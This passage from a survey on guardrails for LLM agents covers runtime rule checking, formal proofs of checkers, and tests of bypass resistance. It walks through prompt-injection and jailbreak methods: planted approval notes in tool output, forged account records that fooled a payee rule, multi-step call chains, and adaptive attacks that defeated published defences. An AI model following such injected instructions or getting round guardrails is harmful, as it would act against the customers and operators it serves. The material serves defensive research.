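| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and the history of each process |

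A check in the kernel covers the most paths but has the least information about each action. It could show that the agent had contacted the payment service, but not that the agent was refunding $450 instead of $45.

To test these predictions, Toyoda and colleagues ran two harnesses, Pi and OpenClaw, with several real controls. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and agentgateway served as gateways, and ActPlane enforced rules in the kernel. Pi ran in every arrangement and OpenClaw in one. Each run replayed the same 15 actions without a language model, and the team compared the control's log with a separate kernel sensor's record of what happened. An action counted as checked if the control evaluated it, prevented if something outside the policy blocked it, and bypassed if neither happened and it took effect. Before each run, the software issued an action that the policy should deny and began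 the run only after the control refused it, so that a control still starting up would not appear to have gaps.

Together, Pi's own permission system and the Microsoft gateway checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or read credentials, took effect unchecked. ActPlane checked seven of those eight actions but missed one network message and all seven tool calls, because it had no hooks for them. Each set-up covered 7 of the 15 actions, and by these counts the two together would have covered 14.

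Adding a gateway to a harness that already checks tool calls gives more information about some calls but doesn't cover any more paths. Five of the 15 paths are not covered by any arrangement outside the kernel. For example, a tool running inside the harness can write a file directly, and a background process can keep running after the call that started it has ended.

The 15 actions exercised only four of the 15 paths, so the table's entries for the other paths come from analysis. A control that covers a given share of paths may also cover a different share of an agent's actions. For example, a refund agent that cannot run code and has a single remote tool server would use only one path, and the simplest gateway would cover everything it does. Removing a path can also be easier than guarding it. In one arrangement, blocking direct network access stopped both of the agent's network actions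 without any policy evaluating them. Toyoda and colleagues measured whether a control made a decision, not whether the decision was right, so a checked action may still have been wrongly allowed.

### Clauses that become rules

An operator can calculate policy coverage only if somebody has written the clauses down. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and found that 61% gave the agent no safety requirements. Another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing unsafe requests, without defining "unsafe". The review didn't examine company policies, which may be more explicit.

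The same study examined three policies with checkable requirements, for an airline's agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. Fixed rules could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, 88 of them with simple checks. The other requirements concerned tone, invented facts, the order of steps in a procedure, and common sense. For example, under the airline's policy, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. The researchers suggest a cruder rule that unlocks the compensation tool only when the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Fixed rules would then cover more of the policy, but a customer who wrote "I want something for the night I spent at the airport" would not receive any compensation.

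A guardrail's measured coverage also depends on which requirements are counted. The medical policy has 88. The researchers set aside 31 that stated background information, concerned the wider system or did not fit the available tools, which left 57. They judged 34 of these enforceable by rules and coded 23. Ten of the other 11 required medical knowledge the team didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. The same guardrail covers 26% of the whole policy, 40% of the relevant requirements or 68% of the enforceable ones. The 40% figure is probably the most useful to an operator, because it is based on every requirement that the agent could break.

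In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) tried to reduce this manual work by having a language model translate the same medical policy into Cedar. The model reads the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and the policy, then drafts rules. Cedar's software checks the draft for syntax errors, conflicting rules and rules with no effect, and a second model compares it with the original wording. The first model then uses both sets of comments to revise the draft.

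Mondl and colleagues report that the Cedar rules cover substantially more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded rules, but they don't say how many clauses are covered. As evidence, they replayed 300 ordinary tasks that agents had carried out with the hand-coded rules switched on, and found that the Cedar rules would have blocked 167 of them (55.7%). They interpret these blocks as violations of the parts of the policy that the hand-coded rules don't cover.

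Rules that are too strict would also produce a high block rate. In 86 of those ordinary runs, the agent tried to write to a patient's record, and the Cedar rules blocked 85 of them. Across all the runs, the most common violations were that the agent had not restated the patient's identity and that the user had not confirmed the entry. If the recorded conversations had no confirmation in the form the software checks for, these rules would block every write, whether or not it was justified.

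Some blocks come from the software behind the hand-coded rules rather than from the policy, because the team also had a model copy constraints from that software to make the comparison fair. One of these constraints, which triggered 280 times, rejects any order for a medical service that states a priority other than "stat", the most urgent level, so an order marked "routine" can never pass. The policy forbids "stat" unless the user has asked for urgency. The two rules don't formally contradict each other, because a "stat" order that the user requested satisfies both.

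According to comments in the published rules, the policy has 56 bullet points. The rules cite 17 of them (30%), which gives a rough measure of clause coverage. This isn't directly comparable with 23 out of 88, since a bullet can contain several requirements. Four sections have no rules, including those on clinical reasoning and refusing misuse, because enforcing them would require judging the agent's prose. Some of the 17 cited bullets are only partly covered. For example, the instruction to retrieve only needed records became a limit of 50 per query, so an agent could still fetch 50 records it had no reason to read.

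Many of the rules also depend on what happened earlier, so a separate program reads the conversation and gives Cedar facts such as "the user has confirmed". Before a prescription, for example, it searches the user's messages for words such as "allergy", "reviewed" or "none", so it might count a user who wrote "none of these look right" as having checked for allergies.

### Rules that depend on the trace

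In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues tested whether the traces in existing benchmarks contain enough history to apply rules of this kind. They replayed the traces through MonPoly, a program that checks a sequence of events against rules about order and time. They didn't run any agents, so the results show which traces a rule would have flagged but not how an agent would have responded to being blocked.

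Most of the traces come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for prompt injection. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and online banking. It includes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases, in which the agent encounters the attacker's instruction while reading an email, file or web page. Ordinary code compares the state of the accounts and mailboxes before and after the run to check whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided an LLM judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

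The other main source is *STAC* (2025), a collection of 483 attacks, each a chain of tool calls in which every call except the last is harmless on its own. *STAC* verified each chain by running it in a simulated environment, and reports an average success rate of 91.2% against the agents tested. A guardrail that judged each call separately would find nothing to block before the final call, and might not block that one either.

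Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules. Each says that a certain kind of action needs an earlier approval. The kinds are deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, and changing a setting or device. In the logic that MonPoly uses, the rule on deletion is

$$\Box\,\forall a.\;\bigl(\text{destructive}(a) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{approved}(a)\bigr)$$

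The square means "at every point in the trace", and the diamond means "at some earlier point". In one *STAC* chain, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a confirmation tool and deletes the entry. The software drops the two reading steps and keeps an approval followed by a deletion, which satisfies the rule. In another chain, the agent sends data out without any earlier approval, and MonPoly reports a violation. At this general level the software also drops each call's arguments, so any earlier approval in the same run satisfies the rule. In our lamp example, a recorded approval of the $45 refund would therefore also allow the $450 refund.

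The table shows the results for AgentDojo runs with the model GPT-4o and for *STAC*.

| Traces | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all settings | 70.1% (1,354 of 1,931) | 29.3% (36 of 123) |
| AgentDojo, banking | 97.4% | 79.2% (19 of 24) |
| AgentDojo, Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| AgentDojo, workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| AgentDojo, travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
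| *STAC* | 71.8% (347 of 483) | No harmless runs |

The banking rules caught almost every attack, but a successful attack was only about 1.2 times as likely to trigger them as a harmless run. With 123 harmless runs in total, the overall false-positive rate could be anywhere from 22.0% to 37.8%. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for a person to review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

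The traces are the main cause. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so none of the 6,899 runs contains an approval. A rule against unapproved transfers therefore flags every transfer, which a keyword list could do just as well, and most legitimate banking tasks involve money. *STAC* has several user messages per run, but only 3 of its 483 chains include an approval before the harmful step. Neither benchmark records the time of each event, so neither can test a rule that consent expires after 24 hours. The researchers showed that MonPoly handles such rules correctly, but on logs they wrote themselves.

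A benchmark can record approvals. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 traces from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks whose policy tells the agent to get confirmation before it changes anything. In 52.5% of the traces, the user gave permission before such a change. τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to measure detection. A benchmark that combined similar conversations with AgentDojo's attacks would let researchers measure detection in traces that include approvals.

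The software that labels events can also mislabel them. At first it treated any tool whose name contained "ack", for "acknowledge", as an approval. The letters also occur in "Slack", so inviting someone to Slack counted as approval for every later action in the run. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection in the Slack setting from 40.3% to 63.9%.

### When the trace itself is false

Traces contain some useful history, such as the accounts the user has paid before. Kekatos and colleagues used it to write a narrower banking rule, which flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared earlier as the sender or recipient in an account record. Counting only alarms from the money rule, replacing the general version with the narrower one reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless runs, but also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. Across 700 harmless banking runs from many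 models, the narrower rule removed 75 alarms. It could not add any, because it flags only transfers that the general rule would also flag.

However, the narrower rule relies on the trace, and an attacker can write to part of it. The team took the 403 attacks that the rule had caught and added one line to the text the agent reads, naming the attacker's account in the format of an account record. The rule then accepted the payee in 94.0% of these attacks. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99.0% of 203 cases. Mentioning the account in an ordinary sentence had no effect, because the software checked only for the record format.

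The repaired rule accepts a payee only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent actually made. The planted lines did not come from a lookup, so none of the altered runs got past the repaired rule, and the detection and false-positive rates did not change. An attacker who controlled the account database or could forge a lookup would still succeed. The weak and repaired rules had identical scores before the planted lines were added, so a benchmark without such an attack would rate them as equally good.

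The equivalent for the shop would be to accept a card number for a refund only from the order system's reply, never from an email that looks like an order record.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event in a trace should carry twelve fields:

- the time, the session and who acted
- the tool, the action, its object and its recipient
- the source of the data and how far the system trusts that source
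- the identifier of any approval
- the state before and after the action

Most of this information is available to the harness when it calls a tool, and auditors would need much of it too. The list has no separate field for an amount, so a refund checker would have to store the $45 with the approval. The fields can also be filled only if the conversation supplies the information, so the approval field would always be empty in a benchmark like AgentDojo, where the user speaks only once.

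### Facts that the guardrail never receives

Even a complete trace may lack the fact that makes an action wrong. Suppose a customer's bank has already reversed the $45 payment for the lamp, and only the shop's finance system records this. The customer asks for a refund and confirms the amount, and the agent calls the refund tool for $45. Every message and tool result looks correct, but the shop has now returned the same payment twice.

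In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) use the term "policy-invisible violation" for an action that the user requested and that fits the conversation, but that breaks a rule because of facts missing from what the agent has read. In their main example, an employee asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in the folder, "Team Reference Sheet", contains staffing plans that only managers and human resources may read. Nobody is attacking the system, and the employee, like the assistant, may not know about the restriction.

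Wu and Gong built a benchmark of 60 such cases and 60 harmless ones in eight categories, including sending data to people who have left and combining internal and public documents in one email. Five models, told to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, each committed the violation in 54 to 59 of the 60 cases. Wu and Gong then added the company's general rules to the prompt, without saying which files or people they applied to. The overall violation rate fell from 95.3% to 40.7%, but one small model still committed the violation in 85.0% of cases. Part of the improvement probably comes from greater caution, since the models still could not look up the decisive facts.

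Wu and Gong also compared two checkers on the recorded runs. A simple content filter, which looked for sums of money and words such as "salary", caught 40.1% of the violations. Sentinel, which had access to a database of the people, documents and permissions involved, caught 87.8%. Each checker raised only five false alarms. Sentinel treats each action as a proposed change to the database, applies it to a copy and tests whether the result breaks any of seven conditions. For instance, if an agent has read an internal financial report and then tries to email a summary to an outside partner, Sentinel links the report to the partner and blocks the email.

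The comparison's design favours Sentinel. Wu and Gong designed the cases and the conditions, and gave Sentinel every relevant fact. The content filter was deliberately basic, so a commercial product might do better, though it couldn't detect a restriction that isn't in the text.

A real company's database would have gaps. Wu and Gong define its coverage as the share of violations for which it holds every necessary fact, and this share sets an upper limit on detection:

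$$\text{detection rate} \le \frac{\text{violations whose necessary facts are all in the database}}{\text{all violations}}$$

They then removed people and documents from the database at random. Detection fell from 100% with the complete database to an average of 86.8% with 90% of the entries left and 51.6% with half left. Removing the most connected outside contact cut detection by 23.3 percentage points, while removing any one of eight others made no difference. Deleting the labels that separate internal from external people and documents reduced detection to 40.0%, even though every entry remained.

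## What a proof guarantees and what must still be tested

A guardrail that has every relevant fact can still make a wrong decision if the program that applies its rules contains a bug. Testing 1,000 refund requests checks the program only on those 1,000, but a proof can cover every possible request, including combinations of amount, customer and history that nobody thought to try.

A machine-checked proof consists of a precise statement, called a theorem, and reasoning detailed enough for a computer to check every step. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. People, search programs or language models can produce the proof by any method, because the kernel checks only the finished result. The Lean Language Reference describes the kernel as doing nothing except checking proofs, so bugs in Lean's proof-writing tools can't make a false theorem pass.

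### What developers can prove

Developers can prove a theorem that the checker returns "allow" only when the policy's conditions hold. The theorem would be just as true if a shop's policy allowed every refund, so it doesn't show that the policy is a good one.

Developers can also prove a property of the policy itself, for example that no sequence of calls leads to a refund larger than the amount the customer confirmed. Sistla and colleagues check such theorems for Tether, over traces of any length. Developers still have to decide which bad outcomes to rule out and state each one formally.

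*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) distinguishes computational verification, which shows that a stated property holds for given inputs, from semantic verification, which would show that an output is right about the world. Guardrail proofs are computational, so they can show that a refund matched the recorded consent, but not that the customer understood the question.

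### LEANGUARD, from tool call to decision

LEANGUARD, the Lean system that handled the lamp refund earlier, proves that its checker applies the policy correctly. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, a customer wants to exchange an item. A note planted in a tool's output tells the agent to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card and says the customer has already approved. The agent follows the note and proposes the exchange.

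As with the lamp refund, LEANGUARD takes its evidence from the shop's own records, so the note's claim of approval has no effect.

The checker then applies three kinds of rules. A permit makes a tool available to the agent, and the checker denies any call to a tool without one. A requirement adds a condition, such as that the customer owns the order and has confirmed this exact exchange. A forbid blocks an action regardless of the other rules, which suits operations such as erasing an audit log.

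Rules can refer to the history through three operators. "Previous" means something held at the last relevant event, "once" means it happened at some earlier point, and "since" means a condition has held continuously from an earlier event until now. The policy author can limit each operator to one customer, conversation or order, so reading one order doesn't count as having read another.

Write *c* for the proposed call together with its evidence and history. For a policy *P*, the condition that LEANGUARD applied to the lamp refund is, in symbols,

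$$D_P(c)=\text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p\in\mathcal P}p(c)\;\land\;\bigwedge_{r\in\mathcal R}r(c)\;\land\;\bigwedge_{f\in\mathcal F}\neg f(c)\;\land\;\text{ErrorFree}_P(c)$$

The large ∨ means "at least one" and the large ∧ means "every". In the exchange, the permit holds, but the customer hasn't confirmed and the gift card isn't on the account, so the checker denies the call. The agent then asks the customer, and the checker allows the corrected call.

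The error condition keeps LEANGUARD from treating missing data as false. Suppose a forbid rule blocks refunds on orders marked as fraudulent, but an order's fraud status is missing from the database. A program that read the missing value as "false" would allow the refund. LEANGUARD treats it as an error and denies the call.

The soundness theorem states that, for every policy *P* and every context *c*,

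$$D_P(c)=\text{allow} \implies c \models P$$

The right-hand side means that *c* satisfies the policy's formal meaning. Sankar and colleagues defined that meaning separately from the program, using a Lean library for reasoning about sequences of events, and proved that the program agrees with it on every possible history. Without the separate definition, the theorem would only compare the program with itself. At build time, Lean checks the proofs, and a script rejects any theorem that depends on an unfinished proof or a non-standard assumption.

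Extending the theorem to the whole shop assumes that the adapter reports the database accurately and that every consequential call passes through the checker. Under those assumptions, the agent cannot make a change that the formal policy denies. However, the theorem doesn't require the policy to allow anything, so a policy without permits would satisfy it by refusing everything.

### The same guarantee at two different costs

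Sankar and colleagues measured the cost first on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which an agent receives a written policy and a set of tools and serves a simulated customer. They used 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks, and turned the enforceable parts of the three policies into 45 rules. Five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted each task once per condition, giving 1,390 runs in each.

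| Condition | Forbidden calls that took effect | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | At least 33 | 72.7% |
| Refusal without explanation | 0 | 68.9% |
| Refusal with the failed rule and a hint | 0 | 70.9% |

The zeros follow from the design, because LEANGUARD passes on only the calls it allows, so only the other figures are informative. The 33 forbidden calls came from 28 runs, about 2% of the total. This count is a lower bound because the researchers could not check consent when they replayed the unguarded runs.

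The drop in success from 72.7% to 70.9% is not statistically significant, but the result is also compatible with a loss of four or five points. The change also differed between settings. With feedback, success rose slightly in the airline and telecom tasks but fell from 73.9% to 66.0% in retail, the setting closest to our shop. One possible cause is a retail rule on repeated changes to an order, which is stricter than the benchmark's own policy and accounts for 158 of the 1,702 stopped calls.

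DTap, the second benchmark, mixes ordinary tasks with attacks. Direct attacks put the malicious instruction in the agent's prompt, and indirect attacks put it in material the agent reads. LEANGUARD's policy for DTap requires an explicit grant for every effect of a call. The agent had grants to read the customer's records and public data, but none to change anything. The table shows results for five of the seven domains tested, with LEANGUARD giving feedback.

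| Domain | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with | Direct attacks that succeeded, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 0.0% |
| All seven | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% |

Indirect attack success fell from 22.3% in unguarded runs to 3.8% in guarded runs. These rates exclude about 10% of the unguarded runs and 14% of the guarded ones, which the benchmark could not score, mostly because conversations grew too long or its judge failed.

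The same soundness theorem applies in both experiments. In τ²-bench, a call could go through once the customer confirmed the change, but in DTap nobody could authorise a booking or a trade, so the checker correctly refused them all. Telecom lost nothing because its ordinary tasks rarely change data. Of the 1,918 ordinary runs that succeeded only without LEANGUARD, 810 first failed on a change that nobody had authorised, and 992 were medical cases in which the checker had refused to register the patient. Only 103 first failed because the checker lacked information or couldn't determine a call's effect.

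Sankar and colleagues therefore describe the zeros in travel and finance as an upper bound on protection. A shop needs an agent that can issue refunds while under attack. Neither experiment tests this, because the τ²-bench runs contain no deliberate attacks and the DTap attack runs allow no changes.

### Where a proved guardrail can still fail

The theorem does not rule out four kinds of failure, and each needs its own test. The trusted base in the last row is the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

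| What can go wrong | Example in the shop | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The policy misstates the intention | A rule refuses a refund of exactly $500 | Independent policy review |
| An input fact is false | The records show consent to $450, not $45 | Mutation tests on the evidence |
| An action skips the check | The agent grants store credit through a script | Live attacks on the running system |
| The trusted base has a fault | A compiler bug changes how the checker behaves | Fuzzing |

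Koomullil measured how much an incomplete policy can miss. In a controlled file system, a checker with Lean-verified conditions blocked 67% of injected unsafe actions, against 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, and it blocked no legitimate deletions or similar actions. It missed the 95% target Koomullil had set in advance. The third of unsafe actions that got through didn't contradict any proof, because the policy lacked the conditions needed to block them. The log of successful attacks showed which conditions were missing.

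Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, found a similar pattern without using proofs. They gave the same security policy to a logic engine, a hand-written scoring program and a language model, and all three judged all 20 test scenarios correctly. Results became much worse when they removed the rules about combinations of actions and about unexpected effects. Twenty scenarios are too few to rank the three methods, but they show how much the results depended on those rules.

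An independent review can look for such gaps before an attacker does, for example by having two people or two models formalise the same text separately and comparing the results. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tried this with eligibility rules from 96 clinical trials, formalised in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. One model wrote a specification, another wrote a program, and the verifier checked whether they matched. They matched on the first attempt in 50 of 52 documents when both models started from the same extracted list of facts, but they matched in only 59.3% of cases when each read the original text, even with the same model in both roles.

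Some of that disagreement probably comes from the instructions, because Maji told one model to read literally and the other to infer what the text implied. Agreement doesn't prove that a reading is right, since two models can misread a sentence in the same way. The comparison is most useful for finding clauses that a person should review. Palumbo and colleagues use a related check, in which a model translates each formal rule back into ordinary language without seeing the original clause, then compares its translation with the clause.

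Simple checks can find some errors in the rules. When *NOMOS* had a model turn written policies into rules, checks against the tool descriptions repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidates for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. One candidate required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action, which blocked the lookups that perform authentication. A checker proved correct would still have enforced this rule, so no customer could have been authenticated.

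*NOMOS* also replays new rules over recorded conversations. In development, this exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in successful runs. Replaying successful runs is good for finding rules that are too strict, but is little help in finding rules that are too weak. In a live test, one rule that was weaker than its original clause let an attacker's calendar entry through.

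In mutation testing, the tester deliberately damages the policy and reruns the test suite to check whether it detects the damage. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) does this to an airline's policy by deleting its 24-hour cancellation clause or changing a "cannot" to a "can". *Text2NGAC* (2026) plants eight kinds of fault in access policies and measures how many its verifier detects. If our shop changed "less than $500" to "$500 or less" and no test result changed, it would know it had no test at exactly $500.

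A policy can pass a mutation test and still be wrong. In Maji's trial with the shared list of facts, the tests caught every planted fault, even though the two models could not have produced different interpretations of the text.

A checker that has been proved correct can still make a wrong decision if it is given false facts. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which uses a language model as its checker, reports a case in which the checker accepted an agent's claim that a $200 gift card covered a $192 fare difference. The airline's system then rejected the payment because the card's balance was too low. A proved checker would make the same mistake if its adapter copied the balance from the agent's message.

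Testers can alter the evidence and see whether the checker rejects it. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) changes details such as identities, the order of events and the version of the stored data. Each altered case has an expected reason for rejection, so a refusal for an unrelated reason doesn't count as a success. In a similar test, the shop could attach a confirmation to the wrong amount or reuse an old one.

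Such tests cannot catch a false fact that is consistent with everything else. In the τ²-bench experiment, one of the incorrect approvals from the simulated confirmation screen left out the customer's payment limit. The researchers found such errors by auditing runs that an LLM judge had flagged as breaking the original policy. The shop could similarly check a sample of its consent records against the conversations behind them.

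An attacker can cause harm without making a forbidden call. In DTap's live attacks, 289 still succeeded against LEANGUARD, although it allowed no changes to the data in any of them. The agent caused the harm through what it wrote, such as a misreported bill or a request for card details under a false pretext. Attacks of this kind on customer-service and travel agents succeeded in 41.0% of unguarded runs and 30.2% of guarded ones. Stopping them would require a separate check on the agent's messages.

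*Trust*, a guide to what Lean users rely on, explains that a proof on its own depends on little more than Lean's logic, the kernel and the computer that runs it. A guardrail is also a running program, so its users must trust the compilers that turn Lean code into machine code. LEANGUARD's users must also trust its adapter and the software that holds each call until the checker decides.

Fuzzing tests these parts by running a program on huge numbers of unusual or malformed inputs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in which an AI agent fuzzed lean-zip, a file-compression program with machine-checked proofs. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run, and it found a way to crash an unverified part of lean-zip. Lean's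 developers fixed the runtime bug in April 2026, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1 (2026-04-14)*. The result supports the proofs, but it also shows why testers should run the whole compiled program.

The kernel can have faults too. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, malicious code could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. This worked even under the strictest checking procedure that Lean recommends. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but an attacker could have combined the bug with a separate flaw in nanoda that has since been fixed.

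This matters little to a team that writes its own proofs in good faith, but it matters more to one that has a language model write them, as Sistla and colleagues do. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, so these teams have good reason to run more than one up-to-date checker. They also need to read the theorem itself, because no checker can verify that it means what they intended.

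### Proving generated code

LEANGUARD's proof covers every policy written in its language. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, instead prove each policy separately. A language model turns a written request into a Python function, along with the conditions that the function should meet. The system resolves ambiguities, with the user's help if available, and runs automatically written tests. A verifier called Nagini then tries to prove

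$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p \;\{C_{\text{post}}\}$$

which means that if the conditions C_pre hold when the function *p* starts, the conditions C_post hold when it finishes. For the shop, C_pre might require valid amounts, and C_post might say that the function returns "allow" only if the refund equals the confirmed amount. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises its work.

Miculicich and colleagues say the user must check the conditions by hand, because a model writes those too. A model also supplies the function's inputs while the agent runs, and the proof does not cover mistakes in those inputs.

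On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, VeriGuard cut average attack success from 51.9% to zero with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks. An LLM judge with the same information also stopped every attack, but the agent completed 40.2% of its tasks. It is hard to credit the proof for this difference. When the researchers added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added formal verification, so there were no successful attacks left for the proof to prevent.

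Protection also depends on how the software responds to a verdict. When VeriGuard only warned the agent and asked for a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded, because the agent could still carry out the unsafe action. On another benchmark, which restricts what certain users may do on websites, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99.0% of forbidden actions, but about one in eleven of its refusals was wrong.

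### Checking a policy that changes

Sankar and colleagues kept their policies fixed throughout each experiment, but a shop may need new rules when it meets a new kind of fraud. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, let a language model propose changes as feedback on past decisions arrives. An ordinary program, rather than a proof assistant such as Lean, accepts a changed policy only if every rule is well-formed and no two rules conflict. Rules *r* and *r′* conflict if

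$$d_r \neq d_{r'} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Scope}(r)\cap\text{Scope}(r')\neq\varnothing$$

where *d* is a rule's decision and its scope is the set of events it covers. For example, "allow refunds under $500" and "refuse refunds without confirmation" conflict over an unconfirmed refund of $45, so the model would have to narrow one of them.

Rules can be consistent and still be wrong, so VEPA also waits for evidence. It counts the past cases that support a rule, *s*, and those that contradict it, *k*, and activates the rule only if a cautious estimate of its error rate is low enough:

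$$Q_{1-\delta}\bigl[\text{Beta}(\alpha_0+k,\;\beta_0+s)\bigr]\le\tau$$

The left-hand side is an upper estimate of the error rate, and τ is the highest rate that the operator accepts. If the operator starts with no view about the rule (α₀ = β₀ = 1), wants 95% confidence and accepts an error rate of up to 10% (τ = 0.1), the rule needs 28 supporting cases and no contradictions. The rule loses its authority if later feedback raises the estimate above τ.

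VEPA measures how many earlier correct decisions an update would break and weighs them against the failures it would repair. It does not guarantee that the update preserves every correct decision, so a new fraud rule could start blocking some honest customers.

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on streams of agent actions from three benchmarks. By the end, active rules covered roughly 80% to 89% of new events. On the covered events, VEPA had the highest F1 scores of the methods tested, including 0.81 and 0.76 on two of the benchmarks. In a mixed stream, removing the verifier lowered F1 by 0.13, more than removing any other part. Checking that rules were valid and consistent therefore also improved accuracy.

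Even with those scores, rules that had passed every check still made many wrong decisions. VEPA's guarantee also doesn't cover the earlier step in which a language model converts each raw event into the form the rules take as input. In the full system, an LLM judge decides the events that no active rule covers, and those decisions have no formal guarantee.

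## Measuring resistance to bypass

An attacker whose request for a wrongful refund fails can reword it, split it into smaller refunds or look for a tool that the guardrail doesn't examine. Testers measure how hard it is to find a bypass by attacking the running system themselves. Their results depend on how much effort they made and how much they knew about the defence.

### Fixed, automated and adaptive tests

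Testers can choose all their attacks in advance, let a program search for new ones, or have people or models that know how the defence works create attacks against it. The last two overlap, because a program can also adapt its attacks to the defence. The table lists the test designs from weakest to strongest.

| Design | If an attack succeeds | If no attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of known attacks | Anyone who copies the attack can get through | The system resists those attacks and perhaps close variants |
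| Automated search with a budget | A bypass exists at that price or less | That program found nothing within its budget |
| Adaptive attack | Someone who studies the defence can defeat it | Skilled attackers failed in the time they had |

BELLS-O's jailbreak test is fixed, and a bad result on a fixed test is strong evidence of weak resistance to bypass. In May 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, attacked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area it tried. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public attack developed for the previous model worked unchanged.

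A good result on a set of public attacks is weaker evidence than a bad one, because developers can block the exact wording of those attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. The set may also omit whole types of attack. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared attacks made in one message with attacks spread over several. The difference between the two success rates ranged from −35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite to +55 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so neither rate can be used to estimate the other.

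The industry consortium MLCommons uses a fixed set to measure how much safety a system loses under attack. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* calls this loss the Resilience Gap:

$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{safety score on ordinary prompts} - \text{safety score under attack}$$

Testers first run a standard safety benchmark, then run a second round with common bypass techniques such as role play, misdirection and encoding. The same automated evaluator grades both rounds, so a change of grader can't cause a difference in scores. Across 39 text models, the average score fell by 19.81 percentage points, and 35 of the models received a lower grade. Across five systems that also accept images, the average score fell by 25.27 points.

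The gap between a model's safety scores with and without jailbreaks can mislead unless both scores are reported. A model that falls from 95% to 75% has a gap of 20 points, while one that falls from 40% to 35% has a gap of only 5 but is much less safe. Operators can't use the first results to choose a product, because MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* does not name the systems it tested.

Automated searches can find attacks that no public list contains, but their failures are hard to interpret. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a defence against prompt injection, describes a search that learns from which of its attacks do better. Against the defended model, the search received no signal for comparing attacks, so it had no basis for improving them. The researchers don't count the search's failure as evidence of robustness and limit their claims to fixed attacks.

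Many defences that initially tested well have failed against adaptive attacks. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tuned attacks to 12 published defences, using human guidance and several kinds of automated search. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the papers introducing the 12 defences had mostly reported success rates near zero.

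PIGuard, which did well on BELLS-O's fixed injections, also shows this gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested it and other defences on a small Qwen model. AgentDojo's built-in attacks had low success rates against the strongest defences, including PIGuard, but the rates rose to as much as 50% when a program revised the attacks after observing how the defended agent responded.

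Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team of experts, working with developers, broke every frontier model it tested, though this has become much harder. The team looks for universal jailbreaks, reusable methods that work across many harmful requests.

A shop needs to know how much effort a bypass takes as well as whether one exists. Few people would spend a month of skilled work on a single $450 refund, but a reusable method might justify that effort, because its developer could claim hundreds of refunds or sell the method to customers who lack the expertise to develop their own.

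### Success over many attempts

The simplest measure is the chance that one attempt succeeds. If that chance is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success within *k* attempts is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

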